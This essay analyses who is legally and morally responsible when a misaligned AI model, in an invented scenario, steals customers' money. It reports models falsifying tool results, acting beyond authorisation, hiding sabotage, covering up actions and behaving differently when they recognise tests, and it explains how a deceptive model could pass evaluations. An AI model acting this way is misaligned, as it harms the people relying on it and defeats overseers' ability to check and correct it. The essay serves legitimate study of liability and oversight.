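The invented company's responsibility depends on what it did, what it knew and how much it could control. It released the model after its own tests had suggested hidden aims, and that remains true whether or not the model has free will. Some facts about the model can also affect the company's responsibility. For example, if nobody could have influenced what the model did after its release, the company had less control than it seemed to have. That would count in the company's favour even if the model had no mind.

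Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. The customers lost 40 million dollars, so whatever one party pays them reduces what the others owe. This may be why people assume that blame divides in the same way. A model has no money, however, so it could not reduce what the company owes.

Hart and Honoré can accept all of this, because their reasons for not tracing responsibility back past a free act were fairness and respect for the person who chose it, not a belief that one person's responsibility reduces another's. Proving that the model had free will wouldn't show that those reasons apply to it.

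### The responsibility gap

A different worry is that nobody will be responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He argued that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning can change its behaviour in ways that neither of them can predict or prevent. It would then be unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be held responsible instead.

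Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The programmers did not choose the target, and if the aircraft makes its own decisions, the officer who sent it could not control what it did. Sparrow thinks punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because only something that can suffer can be punished. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who may act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

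John Danaher argued in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016) that when something terrible happens, people want to punish someone who deserves it. If robots do more and more of the harm, there will often be no one to punish, since a robot can't deserve punishment and the people around it may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher feared that the public would then pick scapegoats or lose faith in the law.

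Together with List's account, these arguments suggest that an AI might be free enough for its act to count as its own, and therefore to break the chain, but that it could not be held responsible in the usual ways. It might lack the moral understanding that blame presupposes, and it would have no money to pay compensation and perhaps no feelings for a punishment to affect. The company could truthfully say that the model stole the money, and the customers would have no recourse.

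Lawyers have described actual cases in similar terms. A 2020 post on Oxford Law Blogs warns that everyone involved might be "doing everything they should" while the machine misbehaves, and that the law doesn't recognise algorithms as actors. One of its examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors had charged nobody when the post appeared, but later that year they charged the safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case now looks more like a reason not to declare a responsibility gap too early, though it also fits Danaher's fear that people will blame whichever human was nearest.

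### Replies to the gap

A later act breaks the chain only if the actor is both free and a responsible agent, so a model's act should not be able to break the chain and leave no one to blame. If a model is as free as a chimpanzee but has no moral understanding, its act doesn't break the chain, and the company is responsible, as it would be if a small child had intervened. If the model does have moral understanding, people can at least blame it. The customers would still bear their losses, as do the victims of any thief who has spent the money.

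Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also supports holding the commander responsible. Nobody thinks that a commander who gives a rifle to an eleven-year-old is innocent of what follows because children are hard to control. Recruiting soldiers under fifteen is a war crime, partly because of what they may do and suffer. Sparrow would agree that it is wrong to send such soldiers or such weapons into battle, and he concludes that armies shouldn't use them. But the danger of a massacre is a large part of what makes that decision wrong, so it is hard to see why the officer who makes it should escape responsibility for the massacre that follows.

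More generally, Nyholm's view implies that if people always start, supervise and manage what an AI does, there will always be someone to hold responsible, even if finding out who takes some work. Hilbert and Kim reach much the same conclusion by tracing human choices through the system's design and use. Sahara Shrestha, in the *George Mason Law Review*, is less optimistic. She distinguishes harms that come from human design, such as flawed code, from harms that come from an AI's individual judgment, which she calls products of "human influence and not human design". A theft by a model that nobody trained to steal is the second kind of harm, and human influence is a weaker ground for blame than human design.

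These replies work best when somebody was careless. If the developer was careful, a gap remains, and it seems better to admit this than to stretch the idea of fault to cover someone. Danaher noted that the retribution gap might even be an opportunity for people who want the law to punish less. English law already tolerates such a gap in Bosque's case, but Bosque had taken the risk himself, unlike the bank's customers. They have a strong claim to their money, whether or not anyone deserves to be punished.

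### Huberman's answer for tort law

Pinchas Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, describes how the gap could arise in a claim for compensation. He starts from the idea that tort law exists to correct a wrong between two parties, so the wrongdoer must repair the loss and the victim is entitled to that repair. If a machine's own learning produced the harm, the loss may not be traceable to anyone's wrongful act, and then nothing connects the victim to a wrongdoer who owes repair. Because the machine has no legal duties, the accident is legally similar to a natural event such as a storm.

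Huberman (2021) explains what is wrong with that result in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. Someone who carelessly hurts a stranger while doing a job has to pay, but might owe nothing if a machine they sent to do the same job caused the harm. That can't be right, since people use such machines for their own benefit, knowing they can't fully control them.

His solution adapts employers' vicarious liability. A court would compare the machine's outward behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. If the machine fell short, the court would treat its act as a wrong and ask whether the act was connected with the characteristic risks of using such a machine. If it was, whoever deployed the machine would have to pay, even if they had been careful.

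Huberman proposes a new category, the pure legal agent, to avoid the objection that an AI is not a legal person. A pure legal agent has no rights or duties itself, but its acts can have legal consequences for others. He thinks the law requires consent and loyalty from human agents because they have interests of their own. Machines have no such interests, he argues, so the law need not require consent or loyalty from them.

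A misaligned AI calls that step into question. Huberman assumes that machines act only for the purposes of whoever deploys them, and that human designers set their ultimate goals. He was writing about accidents caused by machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The model in the invented example was pursuing something nobody had asked for, which is the kind of behaviour the duty of loyalty exists to prevent. The company might argue that the model had gone on a frolic of its own.

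He could answer with *Bushey*, the dry dock case he relies on heavily, because the drunken sailor wasn't serving his employer's purposes either. Theft by a model with access to bank accounts could likewise be a characteristic risk of deploying it. This answer preserves the customers' claim, but it depends less on the model being a faithful instrument than Huberman's theory does.

Other writers also look to vicarious liability. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Vicarious liability*, recommend it for design-defect cases in which they find no suitable person to hold responsible. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, likes the general idea but thinks most of the available versions fail his criteria for a good one, which include fair outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption. He points out that an algorithm is neither a person nor a natural event like a typhoon, since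 somebody trained it and it has an off switch.

Under Huberman's rule, the deployer pays, whether it is a user or a distributor. If a bank deployed a model that another company had trained, the bank might have to compensate its customers for harm caused by aims it had no part in creating, and then try to recover the money from the developer. The rule determines only who pays, so a company that paid could still deny doing anything wrong.

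## What developers can foresee, and whether being deceived excuses them

Whether a company did anything wrong in releasing a model depends largely on what it could have foreseen. The company in the invented example would probably argue that nobody could have predicted this theft and that the model had deceived the company as well as its customers.

### How the description changes the answer

By 2026 any developer could have predicted that a model with hidden aims might deceive people and take resources, but not the amount, route or date of this particular transfer. The customers' lawyers will describe the harm broadly to argue that it was foreseeable, and the company's lawyers will respond that it could not have foreseen this specific transfer.

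Foreseeability stops being a useful test if the harm is described too broadly or too narrowly. "An AI might do some harm" is true of every release, so that description makes every harm foreseeable. With enough detail, every event becomes unforeseeable, even an ordinary car crash, and nobody would ever be liable.

One way to choose the level of detail is to ask what precautions a careful developer would have taken on reading the description. "The model may misuse its access to accounts" is a reason to restrict that access or to make a person approve large transfers. A developer who also knew the day and the amount could have relied on the same precautions. "The model may do some harm" is too vague to justify any precaution except not releasing it. The scope-of-risk test leads to roughly the same level of detail, since it starts from the danger that made the release careless.

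American courts already describe foreseeable harm fairly broadly when they decide whether someone was careless. Cecil Abungu, writing in the *Journal of Tort Law* in 2026, borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Courts describe the harm more narrowly when they decide legal cause, and a claim can fail at that stage because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

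A narrow description is sometimes fair to the developer. Suppose the company had restricted the model's access and required human approval for transfers, and the model had bypassed both by a method no security expert knew about. The company could then argue that it had guarded against theft in every way a reasonable developer would, and that only an unknown route remained. That is a good argument that the company was careful, but it doesn't show that theft by a model was unforeseeable. In the original example, the company had taken no such precautions.

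### Abungu's proposals for American courts

Abungu worries most that judges will dismiss claims before a jury hears them. In an American negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and the jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. Foreseeability can come up in each of these decisions.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a bystander some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because it could not have foreseen any danger to her. A dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should decide whether the harm was too remote.

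State courts still disagree about how foreseeability affects whether there was a duty. According to Abungu, courts in Oregon effectively presume foreseeability. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty too, but let public policy defeat it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a developer an early chance to win.

Abungu makes three proposals for cases where an AI agent injures someone while working with little or no supervision. First, courts should leave the law alone where it already favours injured people, as in Oregon. Second, where judges now examine the particular facts before recognising a duty, they should instead use a broad category and treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent as foreseeable. Third, juries should keep examining the facts when deciding carelessness and remoteness, so that a careful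 developer can still win. In states like Iowa, Abungu would let courts reject the duty on policy grounds only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.

Abungu applies this to the example of a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer's best answer is that it built the agent to schedule efficiently, that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated "this precise failure mode". In a state like New York, that argument might end the case. Under Abungu's category, the patient's estate would get the case to a jury by showing that an agent's failure had caused a personal injury, and the developer could then make the same argument to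 the jury.

Developers use large neural networks, which nobody fully understands, because they perform better than simpler systems that people can inspect. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers benefit from that choice and then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

This argument is persuasive up to a point. The alternatives that Abungu lists include decision trees and sets of written rules, and neither can do what a large language model does. Developers were really choosing whether to release something whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict, and what to let it do, rather than choosing between an opaque model and a slightly less accurate transparent one. But that was still their choice, so the argument holds in a different form.

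The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise the further difficulty that nobody can take precautions against a harm they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broader duty might encourage general precautions such as designs that are easier to inspect.

The proposals would not help the customers in the invented example, who lost money but were not injured. Abungu deliberately excludes purely financial losses, partly to keep the duty from becoming too broad. But treating misalignment as a foreseeable category of failure would be just as useful in a case about money, if a court accepted that the company owed the customers a duty.

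### What developers had published about their own models

The broad description helps the customers only if a reasonable developer had grounds to expect deception. By the summer of 2026, developers had plenty of grounds, many of them in documents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models' misaligned actions as low, though its estimates have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the company raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity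 incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A developer might produce ratings like these in court to show that it hadn't expected any harm, but they are about catastrophes, and the theft of 40 million dollars is not a catastrophe in that sense. The same documents describe smaller misconduct that had already happened. In Anthropic's tests and trial use, Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed, sent emails that nobody had authorised, and aggressively acquired digital tokens that give access to other systems. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview sometimes misbehaved to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of it had, in rare cases, covered up what they had done. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Mythos 5, still occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's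 goals, and studies of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

Anthropic thought most of this came from a simple drive to complete assigned tasks, and found no sign of a consistent hidden goal. The published record therefore gives developers much clearer warning that a model may break rules to get its work done than that it may have secret aims. If the model in the invented example stole the money to buy computing power for a task, the theft resembled behavior developers had already seen on a smaller scale.

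A better-behaved model isn't necessarily less dangerous, either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. The company compared it to a mountain guide whose skill leads clients into more dangerous places.

Anthropic also used a test called SHADE-Arena to measure how well its models could hide sabotage. Testers give a model an ordinary task and tell it to complete a second, suspicious task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read the reasoning, and 16 percent when it couldn't reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal and this level of skill would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That conclusion is reasonable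 for a plan that needs many successful acts of sabotage, but less reassuring for a theft, which has to succeed only once. The test also measures what a model can do when told to, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would try on its own.

The most important warnings were about the tests themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its "biggest challenge" in assessing alignment was that a model might reliably recognise tests and behave differently in them. It tried to reduce the problem by making the tests more realistic, studying real use, and altering the model's internal activity to suppress signs that it recognised a test. It believed these measures were adequate for the models it had. But Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models had. In a separate study of simulated deployments, Anthropic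 noted that models may act differently when they recognise an evaluation, citing its own work and 2026 work by OpenAI and Apollo. The researchers picked their main examples from runs in which the model hadn't mentioned a test, but acknowledged that this fell far short of ruling out subtler forms of awareness.

None of this was obscure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. A rival that published nothing about its own models would not be in a better legal position, because negligence also depends on what a developer should have known, and a reasonable developer reads reports like these.

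### When a model passes because it deceives

The company could reply that these warnings were about AI in general, and that its own model had passed its tests. (In the invented example the tests did suggest hidden aims, but suppose for now that they hadn't.) A pass is normally good evidence that a model is safe, but a model that behaves well only when tested could pass by deceiving its testers.

Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model might behave well for months to avoid getting caught, so its good behaviour would not be enough evidence that it was safe. The company thought this very unlikely in its models at the time, because it expected less successful attempts to have come to light first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure that they would. In his *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the August 2026 assessment, he points out that Anthropic had run a test in which its models had unintended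 internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Being deceived is often an excuse. The nurse who unknowingly injects poison has done nothing wrong, because she had no reason to suspect the syringe. But if a colleague had warned her that morning that someone was tampering with syringes, she would have been careless to give the injection without checking, even though the poisoner would be just as guilty. Holly Smith discusses a similar case in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). A doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read the medical journal that reported the danger. He should have known the treatment was harmful.

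Whether being deceived excuses a developer also depends on who is complaining. A swindler can't defend himself by saying that his victim should have known better. But the bank's customers can make that complaint, because they didn't deceive anyone and had no chance to examine the model. Lending your own savings to a known swindler is foolish, but lending him a neighbour's savings wrongs the neighbour, even if the swindler was convincing.

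Knowing that a model lies doesn't tell a developer which of its statements are false, so it would be unreasonable to expect the developer to detect every deception. But the developer can stop relying on the model's word wherever a lie would do serious harm. It can check the model's work independently and keep the model away from customers' money until a mistake about its aims would do little harm. A developer that did this and was still fooled has a fairly good excuse.

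### Three developers

If a developer tested its model with the best methods available and found nothing wrong, at a time when nobody had seen a model deceive its developers, it is not to blame for the theft. It could not have foreseen the theft in any useful detail. But by 2026 no company training advanced models could honestly claim to be in that position. It could claim at most that it had no warning about its own model, and its excuse would then depend on whether it had acted on the warnings about other developers' models.

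Another developer knows that something is wrong but is misled about how serious it is. Its model has been exaggerating its success at programming tasks. The developer asks the model why, reads a plausible explanation, retrains it and sees the exaggeration stop, but the model has only learned to exaggerate where nobody checks. This developer is partly excused because it investigated and tried to fix the problem. But it was careless if it relied on the model's explanation, because Anthropic had already written that it had "little confidence" in any advanced model to describe its own reasoning completely and accurately. If the developer had instead checked the model's work in real use, and the model had still hidden the problem, the developer would be much harder to blame.

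Developers can also misjudge a problem without being deceived. Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally. It had seen loosely similar misconduct during training, but it wasn't clear how this would carry over to real use. The most worrying behaviour appeared in complex internal work rather than in the tests. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of outside customers, a precaution of the kind that makes an honest misjudgement easier to excuse.

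The company in the original example suspected that the model had hidden aims and released it anyway. The model may have deceived the company about what those aims were, but the company can't claim to have been deceived about the more important fact that the model was probably hiding something.

A developer with doubts about its model may be tempted not to investigate further. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that how much anyone can foresee about an AI depends largely on its creators' diligence, and that courts should ask whether a developer was "willfully blind". The U.S. Supreme Court set a high standard for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that cancelled its remaining tests because it feared the results might meet that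 standard. One that released the model despite its doubts, but took no such steps, is better described as reckless.

### How much a passed test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how deception affects the excuse. Suppose that before any testing, a new model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. Aligned models pass the test 95 percent of the time and otherwise fail by accident. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be misaligned and 800 aligned, and 760 of the aligned ones would pass.

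If a proportion *q* of misaligned models also pass, the chance that a passing model is misaligned is 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.76).

| Share of misaligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 30% | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |
| 70% | 140 | 760 | 15.6% |
| 100% | 200 | 760 | 20.8% |

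If the test catches most misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 20 percent to about 2.6 percent. If 70 percent of misaligned models pass, it lowers the chance only to about 15.6 percent. If they all pass, a pass raises the chance very slightly, because only aligned models ever fail.

Mowshowitz argues that a model's awareness of being tested could undermine Anthropic's tests quite a bit in any case, and does so much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. In the example, the company could be badly wrong about *q* even if the 95 percent figure were accurate. Earlier, in *Claude Mythos*, he argued that a misaligned model would pass all of the evaluations by using relatively simple strategies, although he was confident that Mythos Preview itself was what Anthropic thought it was.

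More testing of the same kind may not help. Suppose that the 140 misaligned models in the 70 percent case passed because they recognise tests. They will all pass a second test, while another 5 percent of the aligned models fail by accident. A model that has passed twice then has a 140 in 862 chance of being misaligned, or about 16.2 percent. A developer whose model has passed one test might therefore learn hardly anything from seeing it pass another ninety-nine.

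The difference between 2.6 and 15.6 percent could determine whether the company is excused. When American juries decide whether someone was careless, they consider how likely and how serious the harm was and what precautions were available. Suppose a misaligned model would certainly steal 40 million dollars, and keeping it away from customers' accounts during further checks would cost 3 million. If the chance that the model is misaligned is 2.6 percent, the expected loss is about 1 million dollars, so a reasonable company might skip the checks. At 15.6 percent, the expected loss is about 6.2 million, and skipping them looks careless.

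A company that believed the lower figure when the higher one was true has a good excuse only if it had good grounds for its belief. The obvious way to get such grounds is to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether the test catches them. In one such exercise, Anthropic's automated audit identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 models that had been instructed to behave oddly. If we treat the other 3 as misaligned models that pass the test, *q* is 30 percent and the chance that a model is misaligned after passing is 7.3 percent. But with only ten trials, the result is statistically compatible with a true value of *q* from about 7 to 65 percent, which puts the chance after a pass anywhere from under 2 percent to nearly 15 percent.

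Anthropic did better in other exercises, catching all four misaligned models in one set and all three in another. However, it had trained the three to commit sabotage but not to conceal it, and only one of its major exercises involved a serious effort to make the misalignment hard to find. A model that is good at hiding could have a much higher *q* than any of these results suggest.

The company could also dispute the 20 percent. If only 1 percent of new models are misaligned, a model that passes has about a 0.7 percent chance of being misaligned, even when 70 percent of misaligned models get through. Anthropic's own case relies partly on a similar argument, since it believes that its training seldom produces models with dangerous, consistent aims. This defence is legitimate, but part of the evidence for it is that earlier models showed no warning signs in use, which is reassuring only if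 the company would have noticed them.

None of this helps a company whose model failed the test. If 70 percent of misaligned models pass, 60 misaligned models and 40 aligned ones fail, so a model that fails has a 60 percent chance of being misaligned. If only 10 percent of misaligned models pass, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Failing is therefore a serious warning even when most deceptive models can pass the test, and the invented company had that warning before it released the model.

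## Whether pressure from competitors reduces the developers' responsibility

The invented company released its model despite the warning from its own tests because a rival was two weeks from releasing one. Real developers are under similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

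The company might argue that this pressure left it no real choice, or that waiting would have been pointless because the rival would have released a similar model anyway. The customers might answer that a company is more to blame if it knows about a danger and races regardless.

### Whether losing a market counts as duress

Hart and Honoré don't treat an act as free if the person did it under serious pressure. The company could try to apply this to its own decision to release the model. Responsibility would then pass back to whoever applied the pressure, such as the rival, the company's investors, or the governments that allowed the race to continue.

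Criminal law excuses some people who act under threats, but only under strict conditions. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the defendant said that a violent drug dealer had threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house. The House of Lords held that duress requires a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant or someone close to him, and no reasonable way to avoid it. A defendant also can't rely on the defence if he chose to mix with criminals and should have foreseen that they might threaten him.

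Losing a market is not a threat of that kind. The company stood to lose money, and it could have avoided endangering its customers by waiting and accepting a smaller market share. It had also chosen to enter a business where it knew it would have competitors. Nobody was demanding that it release the model. A man who threatens someone into committing a burglary wants the burglary to happen, but the rival would have preferred that the company hold its model back.

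If waiting would have bankrupted the company, the managers would have faced a harder choice, and people might blame them less for getting it wrong. But the law doesn't excuse someone who robs a bank to avoid bankruptcy. Contract law does recognise "economic duress", which can release a business from an agreement that someone forced on it by an illegitimate threat. However, judges distinguish such threats from ordinary commercial pressure, and the remedy is against the party who made the threat, not strangers.

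Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This explains why sensible people might release a model too early, but their choice is still free. Feinberg's employer could also predict that doubling the pay would fill the night shifts, but the staff still volunteered.

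Passing responsibility back would also never end, because the company and its rival can each blame the other for the pressure. In *Scott v Shepherd*, the court could trace the firework back through two frightened people to the man who had lit it, but neither competitor is the sole source of the pressure.

Investors and governments may still bear some responsibility. Hilbert lists investors, along with developers, among the people who choose a system's objective, and an investor who insisted on the release after seeing the test results would deserve blame. But as Zimmerman argued, one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. A government that failed to regulate the race left the company free to release its model but did not force it to.

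### Racing to prevent something worse

A defendant who pleads necessity, unlike one who pleads duress, claims to have done the right thing by choosing the lesser of two harms. Some developers make a similar claim about building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

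A defence of necessity generally requires that the defendant acted to prevent a greater and imminent harm, and had no less harmful way to prevent it. Even if the argument about authoritarian states justifies building advanced AI, which many people dispute, it doesn't justify every release. The invented company could have kept developing its model without giving it access to customers' accounts. Its rival was an ordinary competitor, and nothing in the example suggests that the rival's model was more dangerous.

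Someone who acts out of necessity may also have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota court thought the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay for the damage because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. By the same reasoning, a company that had good reasons to race might still owe its customers their money.

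Developers are also not excused just because every competitor takes the same risks. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Although few tugs carried radios at the time, the American judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

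### When a rival would have caused the same harm

The argument that a rival would have released a similar model anyway starts from the ordinary "but for" test for factual cause, and it can be made even if the company had a choice.

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, each carelessly release a misaligned model on the same day. To get more computing power, both models override the safety limits on the same data centre's power supply at the same moment. The building burns down, and either override alone would have caused the fire. As with the two hunters who shoot a third, neither company counts as a cause under the test, even though the building would still be standing if neither had released its model.

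American courts dealt with this problem in cases about railway fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), sparks from an engine started a fire, which merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The court held the railway liable even though the other fire might have done all the damage alone. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts now covers acts that would each, alone, have caused the same physical harm at the same time. Under that section, according to Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". Under this rule, Alder and Birch would both be factual causes of the fire.

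The legal scholar Richard Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, defends a more general rule, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test. It develops an idea in Hart and Honoré's book and is the repair to the "but for" test that Gardner describes. Wright stresses that every condition in the set must actually have been present. In the data centre, one such set contains Alder's override, the power supply and the flammable equipment, but not Birch's override. Those conditions were enough for a fire, but would not have been without Alder's override. The same is true of Birch's override in the set that contains it instead of Alder's.

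In a real race, though, the companies seldom cause the same harm at the same moment. Wright considers a house that burns down before a second fire reaches it. Only the first fire is a cause, because the house was already gone when the second arrived. The company in the original example is like whoever started the first fire. Its model took the 40 million dollars, and the rival's model took nothing, even if it would have emptied the same accounts two weeks later.

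The company might accept that it caused the loss but ask to pay lower damages. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, discusses a draft of another part of the Restatement, under which courts should not reduce damages for real losses because of events that never occurred. Under the draft, a second wrong that does occur doesn't reduce them either. Sebok imagines a basketball player who earns 1 million dollars a year and has five years left on his contract. A careless cyclist ends his career, and a year later a careless doctor does something that would have ended it anyway. The cyclist owes all 5 million under the draft, but would owe only 1 million if the second event had been natural. Sebok can't see why a second wrongdoer should make such a difference, but the draft rule would not help a company whose rival was equally careless.

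The law is less settled if the other cause was innocent. Suppose Birch had tested its model thoroughly and had no reason to expect trouble. Alder could then argue that the owner would have lost the building even if no one had done anything wrong. Sebok reports that the draft takes no position on such cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.*, another case about merging fires, the Wisconsin court said the railway would be liable for its own fire even if a third person had started the other one. The court did not have to decide what would follow if the other fire had been natural.

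Section 27 covers physical harm, so it would apply to the burned data centre but not directly to stolen money. Most cases also don't need a special rule. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), in an opinion by Justice Kafker, Massachusetts's highest court kept the ordinary test for most negligence cases and described cases with several sufficient causes as "exceedingly rare".

### George the chemist

A company that helped cause the harm can still argue that releasing the model wasn't wrong, since refusing would have achieved nothing. Philosophers have discussed this argument since at least the 1970s, often using examples about weapons research.

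Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the job will go to someone with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

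If only consequences count, George should probably take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this left out an important idea, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and on the consequences-only view he would have to set it aside because of somebody else's plans.

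Williams's objection gives a person a reason to refuse. A company may not have the kind of integrity he had in mind, but the engineers and managers who approve a release can.

George's colleague also has a better argument than the invented company does. He says that George would do less harm than his replacement, not that George's choice makes no difference. Some people defend Anthropic this way. In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposes that a careful company has about an 80 percent chance of developing AI quickly without disaster, while its competitors have only a 60 percent chance. If so, the careful company would make things worse by dropping out.

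That may be a good reason for a careful company to stay in the race, but it can't excuse careless releases. The benefit comes entirely from the 20-point difference, which a company loses if it cuts its testing to keep up with competitors. Likewise, if George worked on the weapons as enthusiastically as the other chemist would have, his colleague's argument would fail.

### Glover and the stolen beans

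Jonathan Glover (1975), in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", admitted that the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" is very hard to fault if only consequences count. He distinguished this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he thought was often mistaken.

In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate, so each still takes a hundred beans. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has done anything that any villager could notice. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small for anyone to feel.

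A New York court reached a similar result in 1904 in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, which Wright discusses. Twenty-six mills had polluted a creek and made the land downstream unusable, though no single mill discharged enough to matter. "No one defendant caused that injury," the court said. "All of the defendants did cause it." Under the NESS test, each mill was a cause because, if it took 20 mills to ruin the land, each was a necessary part of some group of 20.

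This is a good reply to a developer who says that its own haste adds very little to the race. If ten companies each cut a month of testing because the others are doing so, each is responsible for part of the resulting danger. But the reply doesn't work against a company that says another would have taken its place, because the total danger would then have been the same, just as twenty-six mills cause the same stench if one of them changes owners.

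The better answer to that company is often that it doesn't know a rival would have taken its place. George's colleague knew who would get the job, but the invented company knew only that a rival was two weeks from a release. The rival might have found hidden aims in its own model and held it back. If there was a 30 percent chance of that, and the rival's model would otherwise have stolen the customers' money, waiting would have given them a 30 percent chance of keeping it.

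Kagan (2011) makes a related point about people who buy meat from factory farms. One purchase usually changes nothing, because shops order chickens in batches. But it might trigger the next order, and that small chance of a large effect has to count. Similarly, one company's delay might persuade a hesitant rival to wait.

Stating the excuse openly can also make it true. If each company announces that its competitors will release their models whatever it does, they all learn not to expect restraint from one another. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, mentions the worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the rather desperate suggestion that philosophers should keep the arguments secret.

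### Racing in spite of a known danger

Race pressure may make the company's conduct worse rather than excuse it. Someone who notices a danger and goes ahead without a good enough reason is reckless, which is worse than the carelessness of not noticing it.

People often take known risks, so it matters what counts as a good enough reason. A surgeon who operates on a failing heart knows that the patient may die, but the patient accepts the risk and stands to benefit. The hypothetical company imposed the risk on its customers for its own benefit.

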